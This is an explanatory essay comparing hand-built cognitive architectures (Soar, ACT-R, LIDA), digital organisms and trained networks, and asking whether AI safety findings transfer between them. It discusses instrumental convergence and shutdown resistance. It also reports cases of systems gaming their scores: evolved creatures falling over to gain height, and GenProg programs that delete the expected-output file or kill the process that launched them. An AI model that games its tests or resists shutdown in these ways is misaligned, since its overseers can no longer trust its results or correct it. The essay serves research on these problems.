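# What hand-built cognitive architectures and digital organisms can teach about trained neural networks

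## Soar, ACT-R, digital organisms and trained networks

A cognitive architecture is a fixed combination of memories, processes and a decision cycle. Programmers can build many different agents on it by changing only the knowledge it contains. Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest architectures still in wide use. Both owe much to Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who argued that psychology needed one working model of the whole mind rather than separate theories of memory, vision and arithmetic.

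Digital organisms are programs or simulated creatures that a computer copies with small random changes and then selects, so their design emerges over many generations. A trained neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called weights, are adjusted automatically during training. Today's language models are networks of this kind.

AI safety researchers have drawn lessons from all of these systems. In a Soar or ACT-R agent, a researcher can identify the rule that produced an action. Nobody wrote such rules for a trained network, and the mechanism that produced an action may not be in any single place. Whether a finding about one kind of system holds for another depends a good deal on how each works.

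### Soar

Soar dates from the early 1980s, and developers have since used it in more than 20 real-world robots as well as in computer games and large simulations. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes its main parts. Working memory holds a graph of symbols representing what the agent currently perceives, its goals, and what it has worked out so far. Procedural memory holds if-then rules that respond to and change the contents of working memory. A third memory stores facts, and a fourth stores past episodes.

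The unit of action in Soar is the operator, which can be external, such as moving a block, or internal, such as adding two numbers. In a simpler rule-based program, each rule contains both a condition and an action, and the program picks one rule at a time. Soar divides the knowledge about an operator among separate rules that propose it, evaluate it and carry it out.

One of Laird's examples is an agent that has to build a tower of blocks at a set location. Suppose three blocks sit on top of other blocks with nothing above them. The decision cycle begins with input, when information about which block rests on which enters working memory. Next, all rules whose conditions match fire in parallel. Some of these rules only add useful descriptions, for instance that an object less than eight inches away is close enough to pick up. A proposal rule fires once for each of the three clear blocks,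 creating three candidate operators that would each move one block to the table.

Evaluation rules then attach preferences to the candidates. A preference can rank one operator above another, mark one as best or worst, reject one, or give its expected reward as a number. In the tower example, a rule rejects any move that would remove a block already in the tower. Rules keep firing until they produce nothing new. Their conclusions are provisional, so if somebody takes a block off the table, the proposal to move it disappears.

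A fixed decision procedure now uses the preferences to select one operator. The procedure is part of the architecture, and people who build Soar agents do not program it. The application rules for the selected operator then fire and write a command for the robot's arm, the output phase sends the command, and the cycle starts again. Laird says real-time behaviour requires a cycle time of around 50 milliseconds, which Soar achieves even with millions of items in its long-term memories.

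Sometimes the decision procedure cannot choose a move from the preferences, for example when the agent has rejected one of the three moves and no rule ranks the other two. Laird calls this an impasse. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has selected an operator but lacks the rules to carry it out.

Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a separate area of working memory with a link to the original state. The ordinary decision cycle runs there too, on the problem of which block to move. The agent can simulate each move and compare the outcomes. If moving the red block would uncover the block that the tower needs next, and moving the blue one would uncover nothing useful, the substate produces a preference for the red block. That preference breaks the tie in the original state, and Soar deletes the substate. If knowledge runs out inside the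 substate, another impasse creates another substate below it. Substates have no direct access to the motors, so their commands must pass through the top state, where other rules can monitor them.

Soar stores the result through chunking. When the new preference appears, Soar finds the rule that created it and lists everything that rule tested. Items from the original state become conditions of a new rule. Soar traces items that existed only in the substate back through the rules that produced them, until only items from the original state remain. In the tower example, the new rule would be roughly that if a clear block covers the block the tower needs next, Soar should prefer to move the clear block. When the same situation comes up again, this rule fires during the normal cycle and no impasse occurs. Although Soar learned the rule without a programmer writing it, anyone who knows Soar's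 notation can read it.

Soar also has reinforcement learning, which adjusts the numerical preferences. After each operator, Soar updates the relevant numbers based on the reward received and the reward expected from the next step. Chunking requires the reasoning in a substate to produce the same result every time, so Soar does not use it where numerical preferences made the decision.

The decision procedure uses the learned numbers only when the other preferences leave the choice open. A programmer can therefore include a rule that rejects collisions, and it will hold from the first run, whatever the agent later learns from reward. Laird considers this a way to reduce dangerous behaviour during learning. The rule only prevents collisions that its conditions describe.

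### ACT-R

ACT-R stands for "adaptive control of thought, rational". Psychologists use it mainly to predict what people will do in a task, including how long they take and where they go wrong. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) credits it with about 1,000 scientific publications.

ACT-R keeps knowledge in two forms. Declarative memory contains facts, each stored as a small record called a chunk. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, gives the example of 3 + 4 = 7, which a chunk stores as a category (addition fact) and its parts. Procedural memory contains production rules, which are if-then pairs such as "if the light is on, press the button". In Soar, "chunk" refers to a learned rule instead.

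In ACT-R, separate modules handle vision, hand movements, goals and the retrieval of facts. Each module communicates with the rest of the system through a buffer that holds one chunk at a time, and production rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) assumes that one rule fires per cycle and that a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. To add 3 and 4, a first rule might match the goal and send a request to declarative memory. The memory module finds the fact that 3 + 4 = 7 and places it in its buffer. A second rule then matches the retrieved fact and writes down 7.

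When several productions match at once, ACT-R adds random noise to each one's utility and picks the production with the highest result. In the 2004 version, utility is the estimated probability that the production will lead to the goal, multiplied by the value of the goal, minus the expected time to reach it. More recent versions keep a running estimate of each production's utility and adjust it whenever a reward arrives.

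For facts, the corresponding quantity is activation. Its main component, base-level activation, depends on how often and how recently the agent has used the fact:

$$B = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of past uses, *t<sub>j</sub>* is the time since the *j*-th use, and *d* is the decay rate, which modellers usually set to 0.5. If an agent used a fact 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, the recent use contributes 4<sup>−0.5</sup> = 0.5 and the older use contributes 100<sup>−0.5</sup> = 0.1. The sum is 0.6, and its natural logarithm is about −0.51.

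A second equation turns activation into the probability that retrieval succeeds:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A-\tau)/s}}$$

In this formula, *A* is the total activation, *τ* is a threshold, and *s* is the amount of noise, typically about 0.4. With a threshold of −1, chosen here for illustration, and no added activation from context, the agent has about a 77% chance of retrieving the fact. If the agent leaves the fact unused for another 96 seconds, the two uses are 100 and 196 seconds old, activation drops to about −1.76, and the probability falls to about 13%. Retrieval also slows as activation falls.

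The other component of activation comes from context. A fact's activation rises when the current goal contains something associated with it, but rises less if that thing has many other associations. Both components are meant to make activation track the odds that a piece of information will be useful now. Anderson cites an analysis of *New York Times* headlines in which the word "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing on a given day but a 75% chance if "virus" also appeared.

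The equations match human data well. In one experiment, people practised for ten days at recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". They got faster with practice, but were slower when the person or the place occurred in three sentences instead of one. Anderson and colleagues report a correlation of .986 between the model's predictions and the recognition times. This is good evidence that ACT-R captures something about human memory, but it isn't evidence about systems that store information differently.

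ACT-R can also learn new rules, by merging two productions that fire one after the other. A merged rule starts with low utility and takes over only after the agent has formed it repeatedly, whereas a new Soar rule is available at once. The two architectures still have a great deal in common, and earlier work described their shared structure in an abstract "Common Model of Cognition". Laird (2022) builds on that work in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*. He also points out that in both architectures an agent's rules cannot test or directly change the agent's activation and utility values, although a researcher with access to the software can read them all.

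In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) warn against treating architectures as interchangeable because they share a label. Soar and ACT-R both run on production rules, but Soar's characteristic behaviour comes from impasses and substates, while ACT-R's comes from buffers, activation and utility. The warning also applies to safety findings. A result that depends on Soar's impasses may not hold even for ACT-R.

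### The global workspace and LIDA

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, explains consciousness in terms of many specialised processes that share one store. The store holds only a little information at a time, so the contents of different processes compete to enter it. Whatever enters is broadcast at once to a wide range of the processes, which can all use it. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) contrasts this arrangement with one in which pairs of modules pass information directly to each other.

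LIDA, the Learning Intelligent Decision Agent, is a hand-built cognitive architecture that implements global workspace theory. *Embodied Intelligence* (Kronsted, Kugele and colleagues, 2022) describes how small special-purpose programs called codelets build a model of the agent's surroundings. Other codelets monitor this model for particular kinds of content, and when one finds a match, it joins with that content to form a coalition. The coalitions compete, and LIDA broadcasts the content of the one with the highest activation to every module. LIDA may then select an action, and it usually learns from the broadcast too.

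LIDA has a global workspace because programmers built one into it. Reading the code will not settle the philosophical question of whether this kind of broadcast amounts to consciousness.

### Digital organisms

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that evolution will happen wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness. Evolution therefore does not require DNA, and all three conditions are easy to arrange in a computer. The digital genome is a data structure, such as a list of instructions or the settings of a robot's controller. The computer replicates the genome by copying it in memory, and mutates it by making random changes to the copy.

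Selection can work in two ways. Engineers who want a particular result write a fitness function, an automatic score that decides which organisms reproduce. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot that has to learn a stable walk, where the fitness function might measure how far the robot gets before it falls. An experimenter could start with 100 random controllers, test each in a simulator, keep the 20 that travelled farthest, and fill the next generation with altered copies of those 20. After many rounds, the robots walk farther. The experimenter never specifies how the legs should move, and the score measures only distance.

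The alternative is to leave out the fitness function and let the organisms compete for resources. The research platform Avida takes this approach. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes its inhabitants as short programs made from 26 possible instructions. Each program contains instructions to set aside space for a daughter program, copy itself into that space, and split the daughter off. Copying errors introduce variation. Programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that replicate more effectively become more common. Biologists use such systems to run evolutionary experiments that would be slow or impossible with living things.

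In both cases people write the world, including the simulator's physics, the instruction set and the conditions for reproduction, but they do not write the organisms. An algorithm can surprise the person who programmed it, because no one can predict what many programs will do without running them. Lehman and colleagues make this point about evolutionary algorithms. It limits what anyone can learn from reading an evolved organism's code, since a reader may see every instruction and still not know what effect it has in a particular world.

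### Trained networks

A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies them by its weights, combines the results over many layers, and outputs numbers. In a language model, the input represents a passage of text, and the output is a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the predictions.

Training requires a loss, a measure of how wrong an output is. The most common method, gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For example, the smallest possible network has a single weight *w* and multiplies its input by *w*. If *w* starts at 1 and the correct output for an input of 2 is 6, the network outputs 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is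 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, *w* increases by 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, to 2.6. The network now outputs 5.2, and the squared error falls to 0.64.

Large language models are trained the same way, with billions of weights and very large amounts of text. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or takes actions, a scoring process assigns each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward, like the fitness function in digital evolution, is what the process optimises, and it is only a proxy for what the designer wants.

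However, evolution tries random changes and needs only a score for each organism, while gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to adjust all the weights together. Evolved systems and neural networks also overlap, since many evolved robots are controlled by small neural networks whose weights came from mutation and selection.

People choose a trained network's arrangement of layers, data, loss and rewards, but not its individual weights. A weight of 0.013 in the middle of the network does not correspond to any rule about blocks or sums.

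### Hand-built, inspectable and learned

These systems can be compared on three separate properties. A system is hand-built if people specified its working parts, and inspectable if a researcher can read its states and rules directly and relate them to its behaviour. The third property is whether it has learned anything. Sorting the systems into readable ones that people wrote and unreadable ones that learned would combine these properties. The table also includes the compiled transformer. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and in a compiled one, software has calculated the weights from a program that a person wrote.

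| System | Hand-built | Inspectable | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar agent with fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soar agent with chunking and reinforcement learning | Partly: people wrote the architecture and the first rules | Yes, including the learned rules | No |
| Evolved organism in a hand-written world | No, only its world | Partly: the code is readable, its effects often are not | Yes within its lifetime, if it has no learning mechanism; selection shaped it beforehand |
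| Compiled transformer | Yes | Yes, by way of the original program | Yes |
| Trained network | No, only its layout and training process | No: the weights are readable only as numbers | No |

Some of these entries are matters of degree. Anderson's model of how people write recursive computer programs has about 500 production rules, few enough for a patient reader to read them all. Laird reports Soar memories with millions of items. Each item is still readable, but nobody will read them all, and it can be hard to foresee how so many rules will interact.

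The differences in the table also limit what a comparison can prove. If a safety method works on a fixed-rule Soar agent and fails on a trained network, the cause could be the learning, the lack of readable parts or the lack of a designer. It could also be the difference in size. Pairs of systems that differ in fewer ways are more informative. For example, switching on chunking in a Soar agent adds learning but leaves the rules readable. A compiled transformer and a trained one have the same kind of mathematical components, so if a method works only on the compiled one, the transformer architecture alone can't explain why it fails on the trained one.

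## Arguments for and against applying findings from one kind of system to another

### Four kinds of claim

A claim that a finding transfers from an ACT-R agent to a language model can mean that the same behaviour is possible in the language model, that the same mechanism produces it there, that it happens about as often, or that a method for measuring it works on both systems. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others, as ACT-R's forgetting curve shows.

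An ACT-R agent can fail to retrieve a fact it once knew. A neural network that learns one task and then trains on another often does much worse on the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The general claim that a learning system can lose what it has learned therefore holds for both.

Forgetting in ACT-R works differently from forgetting in trained networks. ACT-R agents forget because the designers wrote a decay rate into the activation equation. Laird points out that long-term facts stay in memory, but that an agent will never retrieve one whose activation is low enough. A trained network has no decay term, and its weights don't change while it is idle. It forgets when further training changes weights that an earlier task relied on.

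ACT-R's numbers do not apply to trained networks either. In the earlier example, the chance of retrieving a fact fell from 77% to 13% after 96 seconds without use, given a particular decay rate, threshold and noise setting. A trained network would lose nothing in 96 idle seconds, and the ACT-R figures cannot be used to predict how much it would lose in a thousand steps of further training.

Some methods of measurement are easier to apply to neural networks than others. A researcher can read a fact's activation in ACT-R, but a network has no such value. A behavioural test, in which the researcher teaches the system something, lets something else happen, and then tests it again, is easier to reuse. For a network, the researcher would have to count training steps instead of seconds.

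### Search against an imperfect score

The most general argument for transfer starts from Goodhart's law, which in its popular form is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Applied to AI, the law means that any process that searches for high scores will tend to find flaws in the score.

Suppose one robot controller in 10,000 exploits a bug in the simulator and scores 1,000 points, while walking without the exploit never earns more than 50. A random sample of 100 controllers has about a 1% chance of including the exploit. A sample of 50,000 has a more than 99% chance, and a procedure that keeps the highest scorers will then keep the exploit. The calculation is the same whether the controllers are lists of rules or neural networks.

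The calculation depends on the figure of one in 10,000, which varies with the method of search. Evolution makes small changes to organisms that already score well, so it mostly finds exploits close to those organisms. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a system that already produces sensible text, so its attempts tend to resemble such text. The language model might almost never try an exploit that random mutation finds quickly. It could also quickly find an exploit that mutation rarely finds, since it may have read about it. Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason to expect exploits in both kinds of system, but it doesn't help much in predicting how common they will be.

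An experimenter could test the argument by planting a flaw that the search can reach. The argument is supported if exploits become more common as the search gets longer and disappear when the experimenter repairs the flaw and reruns the search. If a much longer search keeps producing solutions that don't exploit the flaw, even though exploits would score higher, something about the system is preventing the effect that Goodhart's law predicts.

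### The knowledge level and instrumental convergence

Another argument for transfer is based on describing agents without saying how they work. Engineers describe computers at several levels, such as circuits, logic and programs, and a programmer needs to know very little about circuits. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) proposed a further level above programs, where an agent has goals, knowledge and a body that can act. One rule, the principle of rationality, governs its behaviour: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

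People describe each other at the knowledge level all the time, predicting what someone will do from that person's goals and knowledge. Someone waiting in a restaurant expects a friend to arrive because the friend knows the address and promised to come, and needs no theory of the friend's brain to expect this. In the same way, a finding about what an agent with certain goals and knowledge will do should hold for a Soar agent, a person or a trained network. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) uses the knowledge level for this reason to study agents whose rules conflict.

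Newell also called the knowledge level radically incomplete. It is good for predicting that people can find their own bedroom or add up a column of numbers, but poor for predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. An agent at the knowledge level never forgets, because Newell defined it as continuing to know whatever it knows. ACT-R's forgetting curve belongs to a lower level of description, so the knowledge level gives no reason to expect the same curve in another system.

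Conflicting goals cause a further gap. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows that one door hides a tiger and the other hides a beautiful rival whom her lover would have to marry. She signals which door he should open, and the story ends there. A reader with a complete list of the princess's goals and knowledge still could not tell which door she chose.

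The instrumental convergence argument, which Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom later developed, is in effect an argument at the knowledge level. Its conclusion is that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Suppose the tower-building agent from the Soar example knows that it will stop if its battery runs out, and that an unfinished tower counts as failure. By the principle of rationality, it will recharge, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying switched on. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose goal is to cure a disease or win at chess. Bostrom also lists keeping one's present goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources as intermediate goals of this kind.

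Since the argument does not refer to rules or weights, its supporters expect it to hold for any sufficiently capable agent. But it does require an agent that has goals beyond its next output and knowledge of what threatens them, and that plans accordingly. A Soar agent with no knowledge of batteries will work until its battery runs out. If an agent also has the goal of obeying an order to shut down, its goals conflict, and the argument does not determine which one it will follow. A Soar programmer can settle the conflict with a rule that rejects any interference with the off switch. The developers of a trained network can train it towards the same result, but they cannot write an equivalent rule.

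It is also unclear how far a trained network has goals and knowledge in Newell's sense. Newell stressed that a system described at one level need not have a description at the next. An arbitrary electronic circuit, for example, may not correspond to any system of logic. To test this for a network, researchers could infer its goals from some of its choices and use them to predict its choices in unrelated tasks. Accurate predictions would support a knowledge-level description. It would count against one if the network chose differently when a question was reworded but contained the same information. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that findings about language models generalise surprisingly poorly from one prompt to another, because the models are sensitive to small differences in wording.

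Researchers have tested language models for instrumental behaviour. A useful test of instrumental convergence would compare how much a system resists shutdown during tasks that shutdown would interrupt and during tasks it would not affect. A system that plans in the way Omohundro and Bostrom describe should resist only in the first case. Equal resistance in both would suggest some other cause, such as imitation of stories about AI.

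### The Common Model of Cognition

John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom argue that human-like minds also share a structure. They proposed a "standard model of the mind" in 2017 and later renamed it the Common Model of Cognition. It has five main parts: perception, movement, working memory, and separate long-term memories for skills and facts. In Laird's description, the parts communicate mainly through working memory, and each cycle selects a single internal action from the memory for skills. Planning and language come from long sequences of these cycles, not from modules of their own.

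If all minds had this structure, a finding about working memory in Soar would have a good chance of holding in other systems. Stocco, Sibert and colleagues found support for the model in human brain data (*Analysis of the human connectome data*, 2021). This evidence does not help much with trained networks, because their designers were not trying to reproduce the human brain's division of labour.

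Critics doubt that the standard model of the mind fits even the systems that inspired it. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, object that similar box-and-arrow diagrams do not prove that two architectures work alike. ACT-R allows one chunk in each buffer, while Soar's working memory has no limit, and ACT-R has no counterpart to Soar's substates. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) adds that physicists can derive predictions from the symmetry laws in their Standard Model, whereas a model of the mind has no obvious equivalent to those laws and no agreed level of detail.

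Laird accepts that the two architectures differ too much for programs to be converted automatically from one to the other, but he also finds similarities, such as separate memories for skills and facts. A finding that depends only on such broad features could hold for both architectures, but a finding about overloaded buffers in ACT-R probably would not.

Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird, who developed the Common Model, did not extend it to language models. Their paper *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research* describes AI systems that produce fluent text as specialised systems with narrow tasks, and says they can give a "false impression of a mind at work". Language models now do far more varied work than that, but a wide range of abilities does not show whether a network stores facts and skills separately. Researchers might find out by damaging the network. If they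 could remove many facts and leave the skills largely intact, that would support a structure like the Common Model's, and studies of modularity in language models have begun to measure this kind of separation. If every cut harmed facts and skills alike, the Common Model would be a poor guide to the network.

### Designers' assumptions and learned representations

A common objection to experiments on hand-built systems is that designers find only what they put in. ACT-R, for example, forgets because its designers included an equation that makes memories decay over time. Likewise, if a programmer writes a rule that protects an agent from being switched off, the agent's self-protection is no evidence that such behaviour would arise without the rule.

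The objection is weaker when a result comes from many rules interacting in ways the designer did not foresee. It is even weaker for digital organisms, since nobody wrote their behaviour. Even an assumption that designers built in can turn out to be wrong. For example, ACT-R's decay equation could have failed to match how quickly people recognised sentences.

Trained networks have their own version of this problem because they learn from text that people wrote. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) considers a language model that responds to a psychological test as a person with a certain condition would. The model may have something like the condition, or it may be reproducing published descriptions of it. The paper proposes having a second language model, exposed to the same literature, forecast the result. If the forecast is right, the experiment does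 not show which explanation is correct. A change that the second model fails to forecast, and that persists when researchers repeat the experiment, is a reason to examine the first model's internal workings, though the paper does not treat it as proof of a condition.

The same check would be useful for safety findings. Researchers have published a lot on exploits, deception and resistance to shutdown, so a language model could show behaviour familiar from hand-built agents because its training data describes it. The behaviour could do just as much harm, but observing it would show only that it can occur, not that the mechanism is the same.

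A second objection is that a trained network may not represent concepts the way a hand-built architecture does. A Soar programmer chooses one symbol to stand for a block and another for the table. Nobody makes these choices for a trained network, which may spread one concept over many units and use the same unit for several concepts. A tool that works in Soar by finding the right symbol would then fail on the network, because no single unit corresponds to that symbol.

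Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, have responded with tools that analyse patterns across many units. To check these tools, they often train a language model to behave oddly in a known way and see whether the tool detects it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results of these checks depend on how the model is trained. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk, adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often.

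Four tools for detecting the quirks gave very different results depending on the training method, the quirk and the type of model. In one method, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for an ordinary stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how unwanted behaviour might arise naturally. Those models were often harder to interpret than models that learned the quirk in a separate stage afterwards. Models that learned a quirk from another model's answers were generally harder still.

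These results come from models with about a billion weights, which is small by current standards. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a measurement method will transfer from a hand-built system to a trained network, since it may not transfer even between two networks that behave alike. *From Prompts to Constructs* similarly argues that behavioural results on GPT-4 do not automatically hold for Claude or LLaMA, because the models differ in architecture and training. A method would deserve more trust if it first succeeded on a system with known workings and then found the same quirk in networks that had acquired it in several ways.

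### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a broader doubt about hand-built systems in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. Sutton argued that this helps at first, but that general methods that use growing computing power, such as search and learning, eventually perform better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

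If trained networks have overtaken hand-built agents, safety research on those agents could look like research on obsolete machines. Soar and ACT-R are clearly open to this objection. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) says that their fixed production rules make them difficult to scale, and *From Language to Action* (2026) says that traditional architectures need extensive engineered knowledge, which makes them hard to adapt to different robots.

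But Sutton's argument is about performance, and a system that performs worse than its competitors can still be useful for studying a problem they share, such as how an agent should act when two of its rules conflict. The essay is a stronger objection to claims that trained networks work the way hand-built systems do. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, and that researchers should instead build systems that can discover them. If he is right, the internal workings of a successful network may look very little like anything a designer would have written.

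Some systems built around language models still have hand-built parts. *From Language to Action* describes a robot controlled by a language model, with working and episodic memories modelled on those of traditional architectures. *Simulating Human Cognition* describes a language model surrounded by replaceable modules for activities such as planning and reflecting. Findings about how Soar agents store and retrieve episodes may apply fairly directly to these outer parts, which people also designed. They apply much less directly to the network that determines how a retrieved memory is used. If developers drop the outer parts as networks improve, even this limited transfer will become less useful.

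### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have a similar problem when they test chemicals on rats to learn about people. The philosopher Daniel Steel called it the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To apply the results to people, a researcher has to know that the relevant process is similar in both species. But a researcher who knew the human process that well would not need the rats. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott sees the same difficulty in studies that use language models as stand-ins for human minds.

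Steel's answer is to compare the two processes stage by stage, concentrating on the stages where they are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce. It causes cancer in rats, but experimenters did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Testing aflatoxin on people would have been unethical.

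Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans break down the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, a product of the poison bound to the DNA of liver cells and led to a characteristic mutation, and laboratory experiments produced the same mutation in human cells. The researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse without tracing the whole process in a living person.

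Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that it lets a researcher infer that a cause also promotes the effect in the target population, if the process is intact in some of that population. The inference does not give the size of the effect, and Russo adds that it does not establish the mechanism either, because different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities.

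Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which a model and its target can differ. Forgetting in ACT-R can illustrate them. Two ACT-R agents that have practised a fact a different number of times differ in the value of a variable, while two agents with decay rates of 0.5 and 0.3 differ in a parameter. A researcher can correct for both differences. A trained network has no decay rate, so it differs from ACT-R in the structure of the process, which adjusting variables or parameters cannot correct.

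Process tracing suits exploits fairly well because much of the process happens outside the network. An attempt hits a flaw in the score and receives a high score, and selection or training then makes similar attempts more common. In both digital evolution and reinforcement learning, people wrote the scoring program and can record what it does without interpreting any weights. The flaw can influence training only through the scores, so if the records show that exploits scored no better than legitimate attempts, the system did not learn to exploit the flaw from its scores. The behaviour might instead have come from the text the model learned from, which is a rival cause, as hepatitis B was for liver cancer. Training another copy with the flaw repaired would help separate the two causes.

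Instrumental convergence is much harder to trace. Its stages would all occur inside the agent, which would have a goal, forecast that shutdown will prevent it from achieving that goal, and make a choice based on that forecast. A researcher could look for each stage in a Soar agent's working memory. In a trained network, the researcher would first have to locate the stages, using the kind of tools that gave Szablewski and colleagues such uneven results.

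If a network already exists, researchers can often avoid the circle more simply by testing the network directly. They can copy it, remove parts of it, retrain it and run it millions of times, none of which they could do to a person. These tests usually provide better evidence than a comparison with a hand-built Soar agent, which is most useful for suggesting what to test.

The circle is harder to escape for systems that nobody has built yet. Khosrowi distinguishes explaining an effect that has already appeared from predicting the effect of something new. In the aflatoxin case, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred. Khosrowi contrasts this with a plan to hand out mosquito nets in a place that has never had them. The nets may have reduced malaria elsewhere, but people in the new place might use them for fishing, and existing data from there cannot show whether they would. Predicting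 how a future network will respond to a flawed score is hard for the same reason, since there are no data yet on that network's responses.

Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process in advance, such as by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes. Developers can similarly search a scoring program for flaws before training begins, although they will not learn from this which flaws the network will find. Khosrowi also suggests asking residents what they would do with the nets. Asking language models is less promising because, according to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, they are poor at predicting their own behaviour unless trained to do so.

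## Recorded cases of digital organisms exploiting their simulators

Researchers who evolve digital organisms have many stories about exploits, in which an organism earns a high score through some flaw instead of doing the intended task. For years they shared these stories mainly in conversation, because journals expect a report of the final, successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts through the field's mailing lists, released them as a preprint in 2018, and published them in *Artificial Life* in 2020. Most of the cases below come from that collection, and some also have an original paper or talk.

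### Flaws in the score

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows creatures made of connected blocks that swim, walk and jump in a simulated physical world. Evolution shaped each creature's body and the small neural network that controlled its joints. Sims kept outtakes of creatures that had found "unexpected methods of cheating".

For one goal, movement over land, Sims scored each creature on its average speed along the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them farther.

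This scored well because toppling moves a tower's midpoint sideways. Suppose a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples without slipping. Its midpoint lands 5 metres to one side, so the tower averages half a metre per second over the ten seconds without taking a step, and a tower twice as tall would score twice as much.

Tall creatures began the trial with stored energy that they could turn into speed. Sims fixed this flaw by making every creature settle first. The simulation ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and movement counted only after that. Under the new rule, creatures evolved to crawl, hop or walk.

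Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower would score nothing.

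According to Lehman and colleagues, some of the next creatures improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. Each was a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. The figures looked like a great success, and Krcah discovered the falling only by watching the creatures move. The second score was closer to what people mean by a jump, but a tall creature could still score well by falling. The collection does not record a third version of the score.

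GenProg applies digital evolution to computer programs instead of creatures. A user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, and GenProg makes random edits to the code. The fitness of each edited program is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order.

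Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, listed further cases from his work on GenProg. One of the first programs his team tried to repair was a web server with a security hole in the code for POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The team had five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page, and GenProg closed the hole by removing the POST feature. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

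In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file containing the correct output. One evolved program deleted the file and output nothing. With the file gone, the tests gave a perfect score to that program and to every other program in the population. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. In another case, two pieces of testing software interpreted an error code differently, so a program that crashed every time passed the tests.

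The fixes were more tests and a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program from damaging anything outside it. Weimer also suggests checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. The sandbox was also necessary because some evolved programs shut down the process that had started them, and others sent the developers so much email that Amazon, whose computers they were running on, suspected spam. These programs may not have been exploits, since random edits can do damage without raising a score.

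Sometimes a score leaves out a requirement that every expert takes for granted, so it doesn't exclude solutions that nobody expected. Christian Gagné and others evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as designs that an earlier study had identified as probably the best possible, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer scored guesses about underground rock layers by a standard measure of how well they accounted for the echoes of controlled explosions. The guesses scored very well, but a geologist who looked at them saw heaps of jagged rock that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

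### Flaws in the simulated world

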